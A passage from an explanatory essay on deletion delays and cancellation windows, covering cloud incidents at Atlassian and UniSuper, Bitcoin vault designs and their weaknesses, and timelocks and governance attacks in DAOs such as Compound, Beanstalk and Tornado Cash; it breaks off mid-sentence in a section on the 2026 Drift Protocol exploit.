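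The change may not have blocked every way to delete a project immediately. A 2026 bug report, GitLab's *Projects scheduled for deletion cannot be deleted immediately*, describes GitLab.com customers who still tried to do so. The website reported success each time, but a database error left the project pending deletion. The error happened to preserve the window, but a person or an agent relying on the success message would have believed the project was gone.

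### Atlassian, April 2022

Atlassian makes Jira and Confluence, which companies use to track work and share documents. In April 2022 its engineers set out to remove an old app called Insight from the sites of customers who had installed it. The team requesting the removal was supposed to give another team a list of the app's identifiers. According to the company's own review, Atlassian (2022), that team instead sent the identifiers of the customers' entire sites.

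The API accepted identifiers for both apps and sites and deleted whatever the identifier referred to, without warning which it was about to delete. Colleagues who reviewed the script checked which part of the API it called and how, but not the identifiers. A trial in Atlassian's test environment couldn't expose the mistake because the identifiers didn't exist there. A first run on 30 real sites went well because that list dated from before the mix-up and contained the right identifiers.

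The main run deleted 883 sites belonging to 775 customers between 07:38 and 08:01 UTC on 5 April. Atlassian restored the first of them on 8 April and the last by 18 April, so some customers were without their sites for up to 14 days. Hardly any data was lost, because Atlassian had backups and could restore most customers' data to a point five minutes before the deletion.

The script already had a safer setting. In an account quoted by TechRadar, Atlassian's chief technology officer, Sri Viswanath, wrote that the script could either mark data for deletion, the normal practice, which left it recoverable, or delete it permanently, which was sometimes necessary for compliance. The engineers had run it with "the wrong execution mode and the wrong list of IDs". Either error alone would have done much less harm. Permanent deletion with the right list would have removed an app that Atlassian no longer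 wanted, and if the sites on the wrong list had only been marked for deletion, Atlassian could have restored them.

A compulsory deletion window would probably have shortened the outage from two weeks to hours for most customers. The first complaint arrived at 07:46, eight minutes into the run, and Atlassian's staff connected it with the script at 08:53, 75 minutes after the first deletion. Even a one-day window would have left them more than 22 hours to cancel. If the script worked at a steady pace, it had deleted roughly 300 sites when the first complaint arrived, and someone who understood the complaint immediately could have stopped the script and saved the other 580 or so.

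This depends on what happens to a site during the window. Atlassian's internal monitoring raised no alarm, because the script deleted the sites through a standard procedure. People noticed because customers couldn't get into their sites. If the sites had kept running for a week before deletion, the engineers would have had little reason to doubt that they had scheduled the removal of an old app, and the first complaint might have come after the sites were deleted.

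The deletion also made it harder for Atlassian and the affected customers to reach each other. Customers normally reported problems through a form that required a valid site address, and theirs no longer existed. The script had also removed the site administrators' contact details, and many of the billing and technical contacts Atlassian tried instead were out of date. A soft delete that hid the sites but kept these records would have let staff contact the administrators.

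The recovery was slow because Atlassian had designed its backups for restoring one site or rebuilding everything after a disaster, and had no procedure for restoring hundreds of sites among thousands still in use. At first, its engineers created a new site for each deleted one and copied the data across in about 70 steps. The new sites had new identifiers, so the engineers had to find and update records in other systems that still contained the old ones. A later method re-created the original records with their original identifiers, which removed more than half of the steps. A soft delete would have kept those records and their identifiers.

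Atlassian promised to prevent any deletion of customer data that hadn't first gone through a soft delete, and to test the reversal before each such operation. The testing is as important as the soft delete, since an untested reversal might also have failed on 883 sites at once. In an August update, Atlassian (2022) reported that it had cut the number of internal services able to make such deletions. By November, Atlassian (2022) was building a 14-day delay during which the site is suspended and its administrators see an alert and can ask for the site back.

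The 14-day window is still in place, but it can be skipped. Atlassian's *Reset and delete all data from your cloud site*, last updated in July 2026, says that customers can restore a deleted product within the window only if nobody has used the "immediate deletion process". The risk is that immediate and delayed deletion again differ by one choice, which a tired engineer or an agent copying an old script can get wrong. It would be safer to start every deletion as a soft delete and require a separate request from a different person to finish it early.

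### UniSuper, 2024

UniSuper is an Australian pension fund with more than 647,000 members. It ran many of its systems on a private cloud, a group of servers that Google reserved for it and managed with VMware software. In 2024 that private cloud disappeared. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024) reports that the outage began on 29 April and that members couldn't log in again until 15 May.

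In early 2023, Google's staff set up the private cloud with an internal tool and left one parameter blank. According to Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024), the system then defaulted to a fixed term of one year, followed by automatic deletion. Google's operators didn't know about this default. When the year was up, the system deleted the private cloud, although nobody had requested it.

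Google normally warns a customer before carrying out a deletion the customer has requested. UniSuper got no warning because it hadn't requested the deletion. This is perverse, because customers most need a warning about deletions they didn't request and don't know about.

A year is far longer than any deletion window that cloud companies advertise. UniSuper could have had the term removed on any day of that year, but it had no reason to look, and the private cloud worked normally until the end. A window can prevent this kind of failure only if somebody knows that it is open. Atlassian's staff understood the mistake within 75 minutes, but by then it was too late to cancel the deletion, and preventing that kind of failure requires a compulsory window.

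The mechanism was almost the reverse of a retention lock, which forbids deletion until a date fixed at the start. This mechanism forced deletion on that date, so forgetting the date was dangerous.

Google retired the faulty tool in the last quarter of 2023, months before the deletion, but the end date the tool had set for UniSuper remained in the system. After the outage, Google cleaned up its database and checked every other private cloud by hand for similar dates.

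UniSuper recovered because it had backups, though the two companies' accounts differ slightly on what survived. In a joint statement with Google on 8 May, UniSuper (2024) said the deletion had hit copies in two geographies and that backups with another provider had minimised the loss of data. Google later described a single private cloud spread over two zones of one region, and said that backups in its own Cloud Storage in that region also survived and helped with the recovery, along with third-party backup software. In both accounts, the duplicate that UniSuper kept in case of an outage gave no protection against deletion, because the same instruction removed both copies.

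Google now keeps a deleted private cloud for seven days. Google Cloud's *Delete a private cloud* says that the customer loses access immediately, but the data stays intact and the virtual machines keep running, so the private cloud can still be restored. Had UniSuper's private cloud entered that state in 2024, its members' failed logins would have revealed the problem days before the deletion became permanent. Seven days is ample time to notice the loss of a system that hundreds of thousands of people use, but not of one that is rarely used.

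Before the seven days begin, the caller chooses a further delay of up to eight hours. Google's website requires at least one hour, but a program can set the delay to zero, so an agent can skip it by itself. Ending the seven days early requires someone else's agreement. Google Cloud's *VMware Engine release notes* record that since September 2025 a customer can do this with temporary privileges, if the person asking gives a reason and a designated approver agrees. The customer can otherwise contact Google's support staff.

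### Who hears about the clock

Google Cloud can still start a deletion countdown without a request from the customer. If Google suspends a project for breaking its rules, it emails the owners, and after nine months of suspension it marks the project for deletion. A project can also be orphaned, which means it has no owner left, for example because the only owner's Google account no longer exists. Google Cloud immediately marks an orphaned project for deletion unless the project meets one of several conditions, such as belonging to an organisation, having a billing account or having recent activity in its logs.

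These exceptions protect most projects that a business depends on. For the rest, the person who would usually receive a warning is, by definition, missing. To recover such a project, a former colleague must prove a legitimate claim to it, and Google's support staff may first spend up to a week trying to reach the registered owners. Cloud Storage may already have deleted the project's files by then.

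A deletion requested by an agent can leave a similar gap. Google's email about a project shutdown goes to the user who started the shutdown and to the registered technical contacts. If the agent was using an engineer's login, the engineer gets the email and may recognise the mistake. If the agent had its own login, of the kind Google provides for programs, presumably nobody reads email sent to it. Someone will then see the warning only if the customer has listed technical contacts beforehand and kept the list up to date as staff leave.

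## Since 2016: Bitcoin vaults that delay withdrawals

Someone who deletes the wrong cloud project can ask the provider for help, but Bitcoin, the digital currency, has no provider. Thousands of computers keep copies of its ledger, the blockchain, and businesses called miners add payments to it in batches called blocks, about one every ten minutes. The network checks that each payment carries a signature made with the right private key, which is a secret number, but it doesn't check who used the key or why. Once a payment is in the blockchain, only the recipient can send the money back. Anyone who knows the key can therefore move the money "instantly, anonymously, and irrevocably", as Möser, Eyal and Sirer wrote in *Bitcoin Covenants*, the 2016 paper that set out the first detailed design for a Bitcoin vault.

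Bitcoin enforces two kinds of delay. An absolute timelock blocks a payment until a given date or block number, as a bank's time lock keeps the door shut until eight on Monday. A relative timelock blocks a payment until a set time has passed since an earlier transaction entered the blockchain. It resembles a delay lock, but the clock starts when the money arrives, not when somebody asks for it. If Ana puts her savings under a one-day relative timelock and leaves them for a year, the lock expires after the first day, and from then on a thief with her key can take everything at once. Retention locks have the same weakness, since they stop protecting a file once its retention period ends.

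### A withdrawal in two steps

For the delay to begin at the withdrawal, a vault needs one transaction that announces the withdrawal and another that completes it, and a thief must not be able to skip the announcement. A short program called a script sets the conditions for spending each sum of bitcoin. Ordinary scripts can check who is spending the money but not where it goes. Möser and colleagues wrote a new instruction that lets a script restrict the next transaction as well. Developers call such a restriction a covenant, after the clauses in property law that limit how an owner can use land.

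With a covenant, the vault works like this:

1. The owner sends money to the vault, which allows it to move only into a waiting stage.
2. To withdraw, the owner uses the vault key to move the money into the waiting stage and names the key that may collect it. This transaction is public, and it starts a relative timelock. The paper's example is 100 blocks, or about 17 hours.
3. After the timelock expires, the holder of the collecting key can send the money anywhere.
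4. Until that happens, the holder of a separate recovery key can divert the money into a new waiting stage with a different collecting key, and the clock starts again from zero.

Suppose Ana's vault holds 2 bitcoins and has a delay of 144 blocks, which is 24 hours on average. She keeps the vault key on her laptop and the recovery key on a sheet of paper in a safe-deposit box. A thief copies the vault key and announces a withdrawal, which enters the blockchain at 22:10 on Monday. A program on Ana's phone sends her an alert. She reads it at 07:00 the next morning and knows she didn't request the withdrawal. The bank's vault has a time lock too, so she can't get her recovery key until the bank opens at 09:00. Her recovery transaction is in the blockchain by 10:50, with more than eleven hours to spare. She waits another day and then moves the money somewhere safe.

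The 24 hours are approximate because miners find blocks at random intervals. About two times in three, 144 blocks take between 22 and 26 hours. A cloud provider destroys an encryption key automatically once its deadline passes, but Ana can still save the money after her deadline if the thief hasn't collected it. However, a competent thief will have a program ready to collect it immediately.

If the thief has copied the recovery key too, neither the thief nor Ana gets the money. The thief diverts it, Ana diverts it back, and each diversion restarts the clock, so she needs to respond only about once a day. The thief could offer to release the money in return for a share, but Möser and colleagues point out that contacting the victim takes effort and gives the police a lead. In a plain-language account, Hacking Distributed's *how to implement secure bitcoin vaults* (2016), they compare the vault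 to reporting a stolen credit card, and argue that thieves who can't expect to keep the money have less reason to steal keys.

### Vaults under today's rules

Bitcoin has not adopted the instruction, so people who want a vault today have to imitate the covenant. The usual method is to sign transactions in advance, which Wang explains in *A Comparison of Bitcoin Covenant Proposals for Vaults*, a 2026 report from MIT's Digital Currency Initiative. Before putting any money in the vault, the owner creates a temporary key and uses it to sign two transactions. One moves the money into the waiting stage, and the other sends it from there to a safe address. The owner then deletes the key so that it can't be used to sign a transaction that spends the money any other way.

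The delay therefore works only if every copy of the key is deleted. Bitcoin can't verify this, and anyone who finds a copy, perhaps in an old backup of the computer, can skip the wait. The owner must also keep the signed transactions, because without the one that starts a withdrawal they may never be able to spend the money.

Pre-signed vaults also require the owner to fix the amounts at the start, so a vault of 2 bitcoins can't pay out half a bitcoin on request. Money sent to the same vault address a second time is lost. Each deposit needs its own temporary key and signed transactions, so someone who saved a little every week would have 52 sets of files to keep after a year.

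Another approach relies on a co-signer, a second party whose signature is also required to spend the money and who agrees to sign only withdrawals that follow the rules. Bitcoin Optech (2026), a newsletter for Bitcoin developers, described a prototype by Johan Halseth in which the co-signers learn as little as possible about the money. The protection depends on the co-signers being honest and keeping their keys safe. In November, Bitcoin Optech (2026) reported on Luke Carriere's draft standard for co-signers' rules. The draft requires at least one way to spend the money without any co-signer, in case they disappear. It leaves open whether that route must have a timelock. Without one, a thief with the right key could use the route to avoid the delay.

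### BIP 345 and its replacement

Changes to Bitcoin's rules usually begin as a numbered Bitcoin Improvement Proposal, or BIP. Bitcoin Optech (2023) reported that James O'Beirne announced one for vaults in January 2023, with a highly trusted route for the money, a less trusted one and a delay. The full proposal, *BIP 345* by O'Beirne and Sanders (2023), followed within weeks. It specified two new instructions, OP_VAULT and OP_VAULT_RECOVER, that would remove most of the rigidity. An owner could make any number of deposits to one vault, withdraw part of the balance, and choose the destination and fee when withdrawing.

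A rescue would also be quicker. In the 2016 design, Ana needs her recovery key to sign the rescue. Under BIP 345, the rescue sends the money to a recovery address that she chose when she set up the vault, and sending money to an address doesn't require its key. She could start the rescue from her phone at seven and leave the paper in the bank until she wanted to spend the money. This lets an owner keep the recovery key somewhere very inconvenient. O'Beirne and Sanders suggest generating it on an old computer and then destroying the computer, or splitting control between devices from different manufacturers.

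O'Beirne withdrew the proposal in May 2025, explaining in *Withdrawing OP_VAULT (BIP-345)* that Salvatore Ingala's more general instruction, OP_CHECKCONTRACTVERIFY, could build the same vaults with a smaller addition to Bitcoin's software. Neither instruction can limit how much an owner withdraws per day, which O'Beirne thought would need another instruction.

Ingala's proposal was still a draft on 24 August 2026. *BIP 443* (Ingala, 2025) leaves the method of activation undecided and marks several sections "TODO". *OP_CHECKCONTRACTVERIFY #32080* (bigspider, 2025), a first version of the code submitted for Bitcoin's main software, includes working vaults. Even with working code, miners and the people who run the software have to adopt a new rule, because no central body can switch it on, and they have argued about covenants for years. In mid-2026 *Bitcoin Covenant Activation*, by the payments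 company Spark, listed no active covenant instruction and put miner support at 0% for the one rival that already had activation software.

### How the proposals compare

Wang compared pre-signed vaults with vaults built from five proposed instructions. To make the comparison fair, Wang assumed transactions of the same shape for every design and added up the blockchain space each design would use, from setting up the vault to either a normal withdrawal or a rescue. Wang also graded how hard each design is to get right, and calls these grades subjective.

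The simplest candidate, OP_CHECKTEMPLATEVERIFY, removes the need to delete a key but still fixes the amounts in advance. Wang considers it suitable for simple vaults and prefers BIP 443 for owners who want to withdraw part of the balance or choose the destination later. More flexible instructions leave more room for error. If a designer using one of them, OP_TXHASH, forgets to rule out a third output, a thief could send the whole balance there without delay.

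*The Cost of Custody* (2026), a Virginia Tech thesis, describes working versions of four of the designs and reports 15 experiments on a private test network. An unsigned website, *Bitcoin Vault Covenants*, gives measurements for the same four designs in virtual bytes (vB), the unit miners use to charge for block space.

| Design | Part of the balance can leave | Who can start a rescue | Deposit and normal withdrawal | Rescue transaction |
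|---|---|---|---|---|
| OP_CHECKTEMPLATEVERIFY | No | Holder of the recovery key | 368 vB | 133 vB |
| BIP 443 | Yes | Anyone | 565 vB | 122 vB |
| BIP 345 | Yes | Holder of an authorisation key | 567 vB | 246 vB |
| OP_CAT with OP_CHECKSIGFROMSTACK | No | Holder of the recovery key | 553 vB | 125 vB |

The differences in size hardly matter to someone protecting 2 bitcoins. If miners charge 50 satoshis per virtual byte (a satoshi is a hundred-millionth of a bitcoin) and a bitcoin costs $64,000, roughly its price in early August 2026, the cheapest rescue costs about $3.90 and the most expensive about $7.90.

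Each use of Ingala's instruction includes a number, the mode, that selects what to check. If the mode has no defined meaning, the check succeeds, so that developers can add meanings later. *Bitcoin Vault Covenants* describes an experiment in which a transaction with no signature emptied a vault that looked correct but had the wrong mode. Ingala judges the risk of such a mistake to be negligible because the mode is a fixed part of the script.

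Fixing the length of the delay in the script keeps a thief from changing it, but also makes any mistake the builder made in setting it permanent. A normal deposit and withdrawal would go through despite the mistake, so the builder has to test the vault by attempting a theft and checking that it fails.

### What the watcher has to do

A Bitcoin vault meets two of the five conditions for a catch better than most cloud services do. If the network itself enforces the covenant and the builder has made no mistake, no option or administrator can skip the delay. A successful rescue also restores all the money apart from fees. The other three conditions still depend on a watcher. *Custody Protocols Using Bitcoin Vaults* (2020) points out that a vault would need a program monitoring the blockchain even if Bitcoin's own rules enforced the timelock. Without one, a thief could take the money after waiting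 a day.

The watcher has to be online at some point during the delay, and the thief chooses when the delay starts. If Ana's phone is off for a two-day hike, her one-day vault doesn't protect her. A longer delay would, but she would also have to wait that long for every ordinary withdrawal.

The watcher also has to recognise the theft. That is easy for Ana, who rarely withdraws anything, and harder for a company that makes withdrawals all day. Wang notes that if the announcement doesn't commit to a destination, an unauthorised withdrawal looks identical to an authorised one until the money has gone. With BIP 345 or BIP 443, the announcement can fix the destination, so a program can compare it with a list of approved addresses and raise the alarm if it isn't listed. The same check would catch a mistake, such as a payment that an employee or an AI agent sends to the wrong address. The program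 would also have to check amounts to catch a payment to an approved supplier that is ten times too large.

Then the rescue has to get into the blockchain in time. On AWS, a request to cancel a deletion goes to the company that is about to carry it out, but a Bitcoin rescue has to compete with other payments for limited space, and miners generally choose those that pay the most. *Bitcoin Covenants* (2020), which has a similar title to the 2016 paper, warns that a transaction with a fee fixed in advance can wait a long time when the network is busy.

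This puts the owner of a pre-signed vault at a disadvantage. The rescue's fee may have been set three years earlier, when it seemed generous, while the thief chooses a fee when collecting the money. The owner has a head start of 144 blocks, or about a day, so the congestion matters only if it lasts about that long, but a thief can wait for a busy week. Some pre-signed vaults let the owner add money for fees, which helps if the owner has it ready.

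Under BIP 443 the fee has to come from outside the vault, so the watcher needs a separate wallet with enough money to pay it. If the watcher is even a few dollars short, the vault could fail, however much bitcoin it holds. O'Beirne and Sanders warn that an owner who specifies a fee wallet in advance might lose it, or a thief might get into it, before it is needed.

Thieves can also make a rescue harder. *Bitcoin Vault Covenants* describes an attack on an OP_CHECKTEMPLATEVERIFY vault in which the thief attaches a chain of 25 low-fee transactions to the announced withdrawal. In a test, the chain reached the Bitcoin software's limit on how many unconfirmed transactions can depend on another, so the software refused the rescue. The attack cost less than 0.05% of the vault's balance.

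If a vault allows partial withdrawals, a thief with the withdrawal key can split the balance into hundreds of pieces, and the watcher has to pay a fee to rescue each one. At the very high fee rate of 500 satoshis per virtual byte (vB), about 820 rescues would use up the value of a vault holding half a bitcoin, according to the website. But each split takes 162 vB, more than the 122 vB for a rescue under BIP 443, so the thief would spend about 0.66 bitcoin to attack a vault worth 0.5.

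The attack makes sense only if the watcher's fee wallet runs out early. If the watcher can afford 50 rescues and the thief makes 200 equal pieces, the thief gets 150 of them, worth 0.375 bitcoin, for about 0.25 bitcoin in fees. A quick watcher can limit the loss by rescuing the part the thief hasn't split yet, and by combining several rescues in one transaction, which the site found saves 40–45%.

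### Rescues that nobody wanted

An unnecessary cancellation in a vault stops a payment that the owner wanted to make, whereas on a cloud service it usually just leaves a resource in place for longer. In the BIP 443 vault on the website, anyone who knows the vault's address can start a rescue without a key. A stranger with a grudge could do this every time Ana announced a withdrawal. At 50 satoshis per virtual byte, the stranger would pay about $3.90 each time, and Ana would already have paid about $4.90 for the announcement. The money would be safe at her recovery address, but she would have to fetch the paper from the bank before she could spend the money.

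BIP 345 lets an owner require an extra key to start a rescue. This stops strangers from starting one, but an owner who loses the key can no longer stop a thief. *The Cost of Custody* concludes that no vault can both let anyone start a rescue and prevent malicious ones. That is close to true by definition, since the network can't detect motives, but it means owners have to choose. An exchange that pays customers all day would probably want the extra key, but for a family that withdraws money once in ten years, losing the key is a greater risk than a malicious rescue.

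The harm a thief can do with a stolen recovery key depends on the vault's design and on which key is stolen. In BIP 345, a thief with the authorisation key can block withdrawals but can't redirect the money, because its destination is fixed. A thief with the key to the recovery address can do much more harm. If anyone can start a recovery, the thief can start one and spend the money as soon as it arrives. The OP_CAT vault on the website is just as exposed, because its recovery key can send the money anywhere immediately.

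An owner can put a second timelock on the recovery address. O'Beirne and Sanders suggest a long one for owners who want to prove to an attacker threatening them that they can't reach the money.

### The Coldcard thefts of July 2026

Wang illustrates the threat that vaults address with a series of thefts from users of Coldcard, a device that creates and stores Bitcoin keys offline. A 2021 software change had made the keys much less random than the device's maker, Coinkite, intended. On one model, the Mk3, they had roughly 40 bits of randomness instead of the intended 128, according to Bitcoin Optech (2026). That leaves about a trillion possibilities, few enough for a computer to try them all, so the thieves could work out keys without touching a device. Several developers reproduced the attack almost immediately with the help of AI models.

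In the first wave, thieves took about 594 bitcoins from around 500 wallets in roughly 25 minutes, according to TRM Labs figures cited in CryptoCube's *The Coldcard Hack*. By 3 August, four waves had affected more than 5,200 addresses, with losses of $116 million, according to Grigera Naón (2026) in *Bitcoin owners rocked by $116 million hack*. TRM Labs' *The Largest Hardware Wallet Exploit of 2026* gives a preliminary figure of about 1,816 bitcoins for those losses. By 4 August, the research firm Galaxy had confirmed the theft of 1,596 bitcoins from roughly 7,300 addresses and put the total near 2,000 with suspected cases included, according to hodlonaut (2026) in *The Paranoid Wallet*.

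Twenty-five minutes is two or three blocks, so the first victims had no realistic chance to react. A one-day delay would have given them a chance, but with little time to spare. Bitcoin Optech dates the first thefts to 29 July and their discovery to the 30th, and developers needed part of that day to find the cause. Wublock notes in *Coldcard's Five-Year Vulnerability* that some of the money hadn't moved for years. Its owners may rarely check their wallets, so they would have needed a program to alert them or a delay long enough for the news to reach them.

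Congestion probably wouldn't have prevented the rescues. Even at BIP 345's 246 vB each, 7,300 rescues would fill fewer than two blocks, and a one-day delay lasts about 144 blocks.

The recovery key must not share the flaw, which is a harder requirement to meet. Someone who had bought two Coldcards, one for everyday withdrawals and one for recovery, could have had two guessable keys. Bankers in the 1870s had the same problem with their time locks, where a second clock movement helped only if the two didn't stop for the same reason. A recovery key from another manufacturer's device, as BIP 345 suggests, would have been much safer in July.

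All of this is hypothetical, because few people seem to use vaults. Some large custodians, which hold bitcoin for other people, reportedly use pre-signed vaults without publicising it. Revault's developers paused work on their open-source vault for organisations, partly for lack of serious interest. This may reflect the inconvenience of today's vaults more than a lack of demand for the delay. There also appears to be no documented case of a vault stopping a theft, though one may have gone unreported, because a custodian would have little reason to reveal that someone had got hold of its keys.

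## Since the late 2010s: public delays on changes to smart contracts

Few people seem to use Bitcoin vaults, but public delays are common on Ethereum, a blockchain that also runs programs called smart contracts. A smart contract can hold money and pay it out by fixed rules. Some lend customers' deposits to borrowers or exchange one cryptocurrency for another without a bank employee's approval.

Somebody usually keeps the power to change a smart contract's rules, because programs have bugs and market conditions change. A lending contract might let its administrator set interest rates or replace the code that decides who can withdraw. A thief with that power could take the deposits, so many projects give this power to a timelock contract, a program that holds each change in a public queue for a set time before carrying it out. In many projects, the holders of a tradable token vote on whether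 to queue a change. Such a project is called a decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO.

### From vote to execution

Compound, a lending service, has one of the most widely copied designs. A proposal contains a description and the exact instructions that the timelock will send to other contracts. According to Compound, anyone with more than 25,000 COMP, its token, can submit one. About two days later, holders begin a three-day vote. A proposal with a majority and at least 400,000 votes then joins the queue, where it stays for at least two days, so a change takes at least a week.

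After the wait, anyone can execute the change through the timelock. The blogger cursedid0l explains in *Compound v2 proposal execution and timelock* that the change expires if nobody does so within 14 days. Forgetting is therefore harmless, as it is with a delay safe, but the expiry is unlikely to stop an attacker.

OpenZeppelin, which publishes ready-made contract code, describes the same process as a series of states. Scheduling a change moves it from "unset" to "waiting" and starts the timer. When the timer runs out, the change is "ready", and executing it makes it "done". Cancelling returns it to "unset", so anyone who still wants the change must schedule it again and wait the full time. The delay also applies to changes to the minimum wait itself, so an administrator who wants to cut it from two days to an hour must schedule the cut and wait two days.

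The delays are short. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) examined 48 large DAOs, 24 of which vote on the blockchain itself. Nine of the 24 had no delay between approval and execution, and the other 15 waited one to three days.

### A queue that anyone can read

Anyone can see a change waiting in a timelock, whereas only people with access to a company's account can see an agent's request to schedule the deletion of its encryption key. Services of this kind hold more than $150 billion, so many people have a financial reason to read pending changes. Delay and publicity should therefore have their best chance of catching mistakes here.

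OpenZeppelin says the minimum delay gives users who disagree with a change time to leave or to persuade someone with the power to cancel it. Unlike a cloud customer, a depositor can withdraw in time and be safe even if everyone else ignores the warning. This option isn't available for the project's own treasury, which attackers often target.

In practice, few people read the code. Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues (2024) found in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on DAOs, that on average only 5% of a project's tokens are used in a vote. Holders often delegate their votes to representatives, and Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues (2026) report in *Systematizing DAO Governance* that the ten largest representatives in the median DAO control about 98% of delegated votes. Ten people may therefore decide the outcome of a queued change that anyone can inspect.

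Those readers mostly rely on the description, according to *Mind the Gap* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers looked for mismatches between descriptions and code in more than 10,000 executed proposals and found 69 previously unreported cases with clear malicious intent. Together these involved just over 500 ether, Ethereum's currency, a small sum for the field. Another 475 proposals had mismatches that were careless rather than hostile.

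### Compound, 2021: waiting for the repair

On 29 September 2021 Compound executed Proposal 62, which changed how the protocol distributed COMP rewards to users. COMP holders had approved it by 729,781 votes to none. The new code contained a bug that let some users claim far more COMP than they had earned. Anyone could have read the code during the vote and the two days in the queue, but nobody caught the bug.

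Robert Leshner, founder of the company that built Compound, said there were "no admin controls or community tools" to stop the payments, and that any change had to go through the seven-day process. Compound had adopted this process partly to prevent anyone from rushing malicious code through, according to Blockworks, but the same delay applied to the repair.

Within hours of the discovery, someone using the name Arr00 submitted Proposal 63, which would have suspended the rewards. It passed, but it would also have broken other companies' programs that claimed COMP automatically, and Arr00 cancelled it on 6 October. According to Compound Digest's *Compound Treasury Updates, COMP Bug Fix, Dynamic Risk Parameters* (2021), a better repair, Proposal 64, took effect on 8 October, nine days after the bug.

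The wait was expensive because users took more than half of the wrongly claimed COMP after the bug was public knowledge. Leshner had estimated a worst case of 280,000 COMP, worth about $80 million, according to The Block's *Compound bug leaves $80 million in COMP at risk of being misrewarded*. Users had by then wrongly claimed up to 168,000. By mid-October, they had wrongly claimed about 363,000 and returned 163,000. The total probably exceeded Leshner's worst case because more COMP flowed in from a reserve during the wait.

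A shorter timelock would not have helped much, since the queue accounts for only two of the seven days and the vote for most of the rest. The process also caught one mistake, in Proposal 63. People write emergency repairs in a hurry, so a repair needs checking at least as much as an ordinary change. Compound's main problem was that it could not stop the payments while people checked the repair.

### Beanstalk and Tornado Cash: hostile proposals in public view

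Beanstalk issued a token designed to keep a steady value. Under Beanstalk's rules, holders of two-thirds of the votes could pass and immediately execute an emergency proposal once it had been public for a day. In April 2022 an attacker submitted a proposal that claimed to donate money to Ukraine but contained code to take Beanstalk's assets.

After the 24 hours, on 17 April, the attacker took a flash loan of about $1 billion. A flash loan needs no collateral because the borrower takes and repays it within a single transaction. The attacker used the loan to buy 79% of the votes, according to Halborn, a security company. In the same transaction, the attacker passed the proposal, took the assets and repaid the loan, keeping about $76 million. CertiK's *Revisiting Beanstalk Farms Exploit* puts the total loss at about $182 million.

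Beanstalk's one-day delay was badly placed because it came before the decisive votes. Compound's delay comes after the vote, so everyone knows that a queued change will happen unless somebody stops it. Anyone who found the theft in the code of the Beanstalk proposal would also have seen that the proposal had little support and no obvious way to win. Beanstalk Farms' *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022) reports that the development team shut down voting and paused the protocol soon after the theft. The team could presumably have done so a day earlier if anyone had understood the proposal.

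Beanstalk could also have blocked the attack without relying on anyone to read the proposal. Many DAOs count only the tokens that each voter held at a set moment between the proposal and the vote. A flash loan lasts for one transaction, so an attacker who borrows tokens to submit a proposal has to return them before that moment. The delay works in the same way as a time lock on a shop's safe, which stops a robber who can't wait for it to open.

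On 20 May 2023, an attacker took control of the voting system of Tornado Cash, a service that obscures where cryptocurrency came from. The attacker had submitted a proposal that closely imitated an earlier, accepted one but added a function that let its contract destroy itself. After token holders approved the proposal, the attacker triggered the function and put malicious code in the contract's place. Fortune (2023) reports a loss of more than $1 million, while OpenZeppelin (2023) gives about $750,000. Within a week the attacker had proposed handing control back, and token holders agreed.

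The code that ran was different from the code people had been able to read. Blockworks' *Hijacker's Remorse in Tornado Cash Governance Tussle?* calls this "a bait and switch". A reviewer who compared the proposal line by line with the one it was modeled on could still have found the extra function and asked why a routine change needed it, but the resemblance gave reviewers a reason to skim. A longer delay would not have given them a reason to read more closely. A check that blocks code that has changed since the vote would have stopped the switch.

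Software can also help check proposals. Cai and colleagues built a program that simulates a proposal while the vote is still open, then requires a language model to find words in the description that justify each action. In tests, it detected 98.3% of mismatches between descriptions and actions, and about 18% of its alerts were false. It might have flagged Beanstalk's supposed donation, because a description of a gift to Ukraine would not justify paying the attacker. The Tornado Cash attack would have been harder to detect because the attacker replaced the code after the vote.

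### Proposals that somebody stopped

Thefts attract more attention than cancelled proposals, so the famous cases make delays look less effective than they are. Feichtinger and colleagues describe several attacks that failed. In September 2021 a proposal to take over Venus, a lending service, promised $29 million in tokens to its supporters and passed, but the developers cancelled it. In July 2022 an attacker used a false description to disguise a proposal to seize Yam Finance's $3.1 million treasury. The team cancelled it after somebody alerted them.

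In December 2023, Kleros, an arbitration service, caught an attempt to take 46 ether through a proposal. The attacker had submitted it in an unusual way, most likely to avoid the project's automatic notifications, but somebody found it and filed a counter-proposal, which won.

Aave, another lending service, had cancelled nine proposals after they passed, according to Pahari and colleagues. They don't say how many of the nine were mistakes. They mention a sudden change in the market as one reason to cancel, since it can make a sensible proposal harmful within days.

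Pahari and colleagues come closest to a count across projects, covering ten attacks in which somebody acquired enough tokens to push through a hostile proposal. Five failed, all in projects where a trusted person or group could veto the proposal or refuse to carry it out. Of the five that succeeded, the paper mentions only one where somebody had a veto. If nobody could block the other four, attacks failed in five of the six cases where someone could block the proposal and in none of the four where nobody could. Ten cases are very few, and projects that appoint someone with a veto may be more careful in other ways. Still, the pattern is what we would expect from the five conditions for a catch, because a delay is of little use to people who can't cancel the proposal.

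The exception was Yuan Finance, where the people with the veto didn't use it on the first hostile proposal. They blocked later attempts, but the attacker had already taken about $280,000. In February 2022, members of Build Finance spotted a hostile proposal, urged each other on the project's chat channel to vote against it, and defeated it. The attacker moved the tokens to another wallet and the next day submitted a second proposal, which nobody noticed. It cost the project about $470,000.

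In 2023, an attacker tested whether anyone was still paying attention to Synthetify, a nearly abandoned project, by submitting more than 20 pointless proposals over two months. Each was open for seven days, and nobody else voted on any of them. The attacker then used the next proposal to take the project's money. A longer voting period would have made no difference, because nobody was checking the proposals.

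Repeated proposals can also wear down opposition in a busy project. In 2024 a group made three similar attempts on Compound, and each drew fewer votes against it than the one before. On the third, in July, 82% of the votes in favour arrived in the final 34 minutes, and the proposal passed by fewer than 50,000 votes. It still had to wait in the queue, but Compound had no independent person or group who could veto it. Holders later voted to appoint one.

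### Drift Protocol, 2026

At Drift, a large derivatives exchange on the Solana blockchain, a Security Council held the administrator's powers. Around 27 March 2026, Drift replaced the council's configuration because the council's membership was changing. Under the new configuration, the council had five members, any two of whom could act together, and a timelock of zero seconds, according to the security company Blockaid.

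An attacker had been preparing since 23 March. A Solana transaction normally expires about 90 seconds after someone prepares it, but a feature called a durable nonce keeps it valid indefinitely. The attacker tricked two council members into signing transactions that looked harmless but handed over the administrator's powers, then kept the signed transactions for later. After the change of council, the attacker obtained signatures again (c4lvin, 2026, *Reflections on the Drift Protocol Exploit*).

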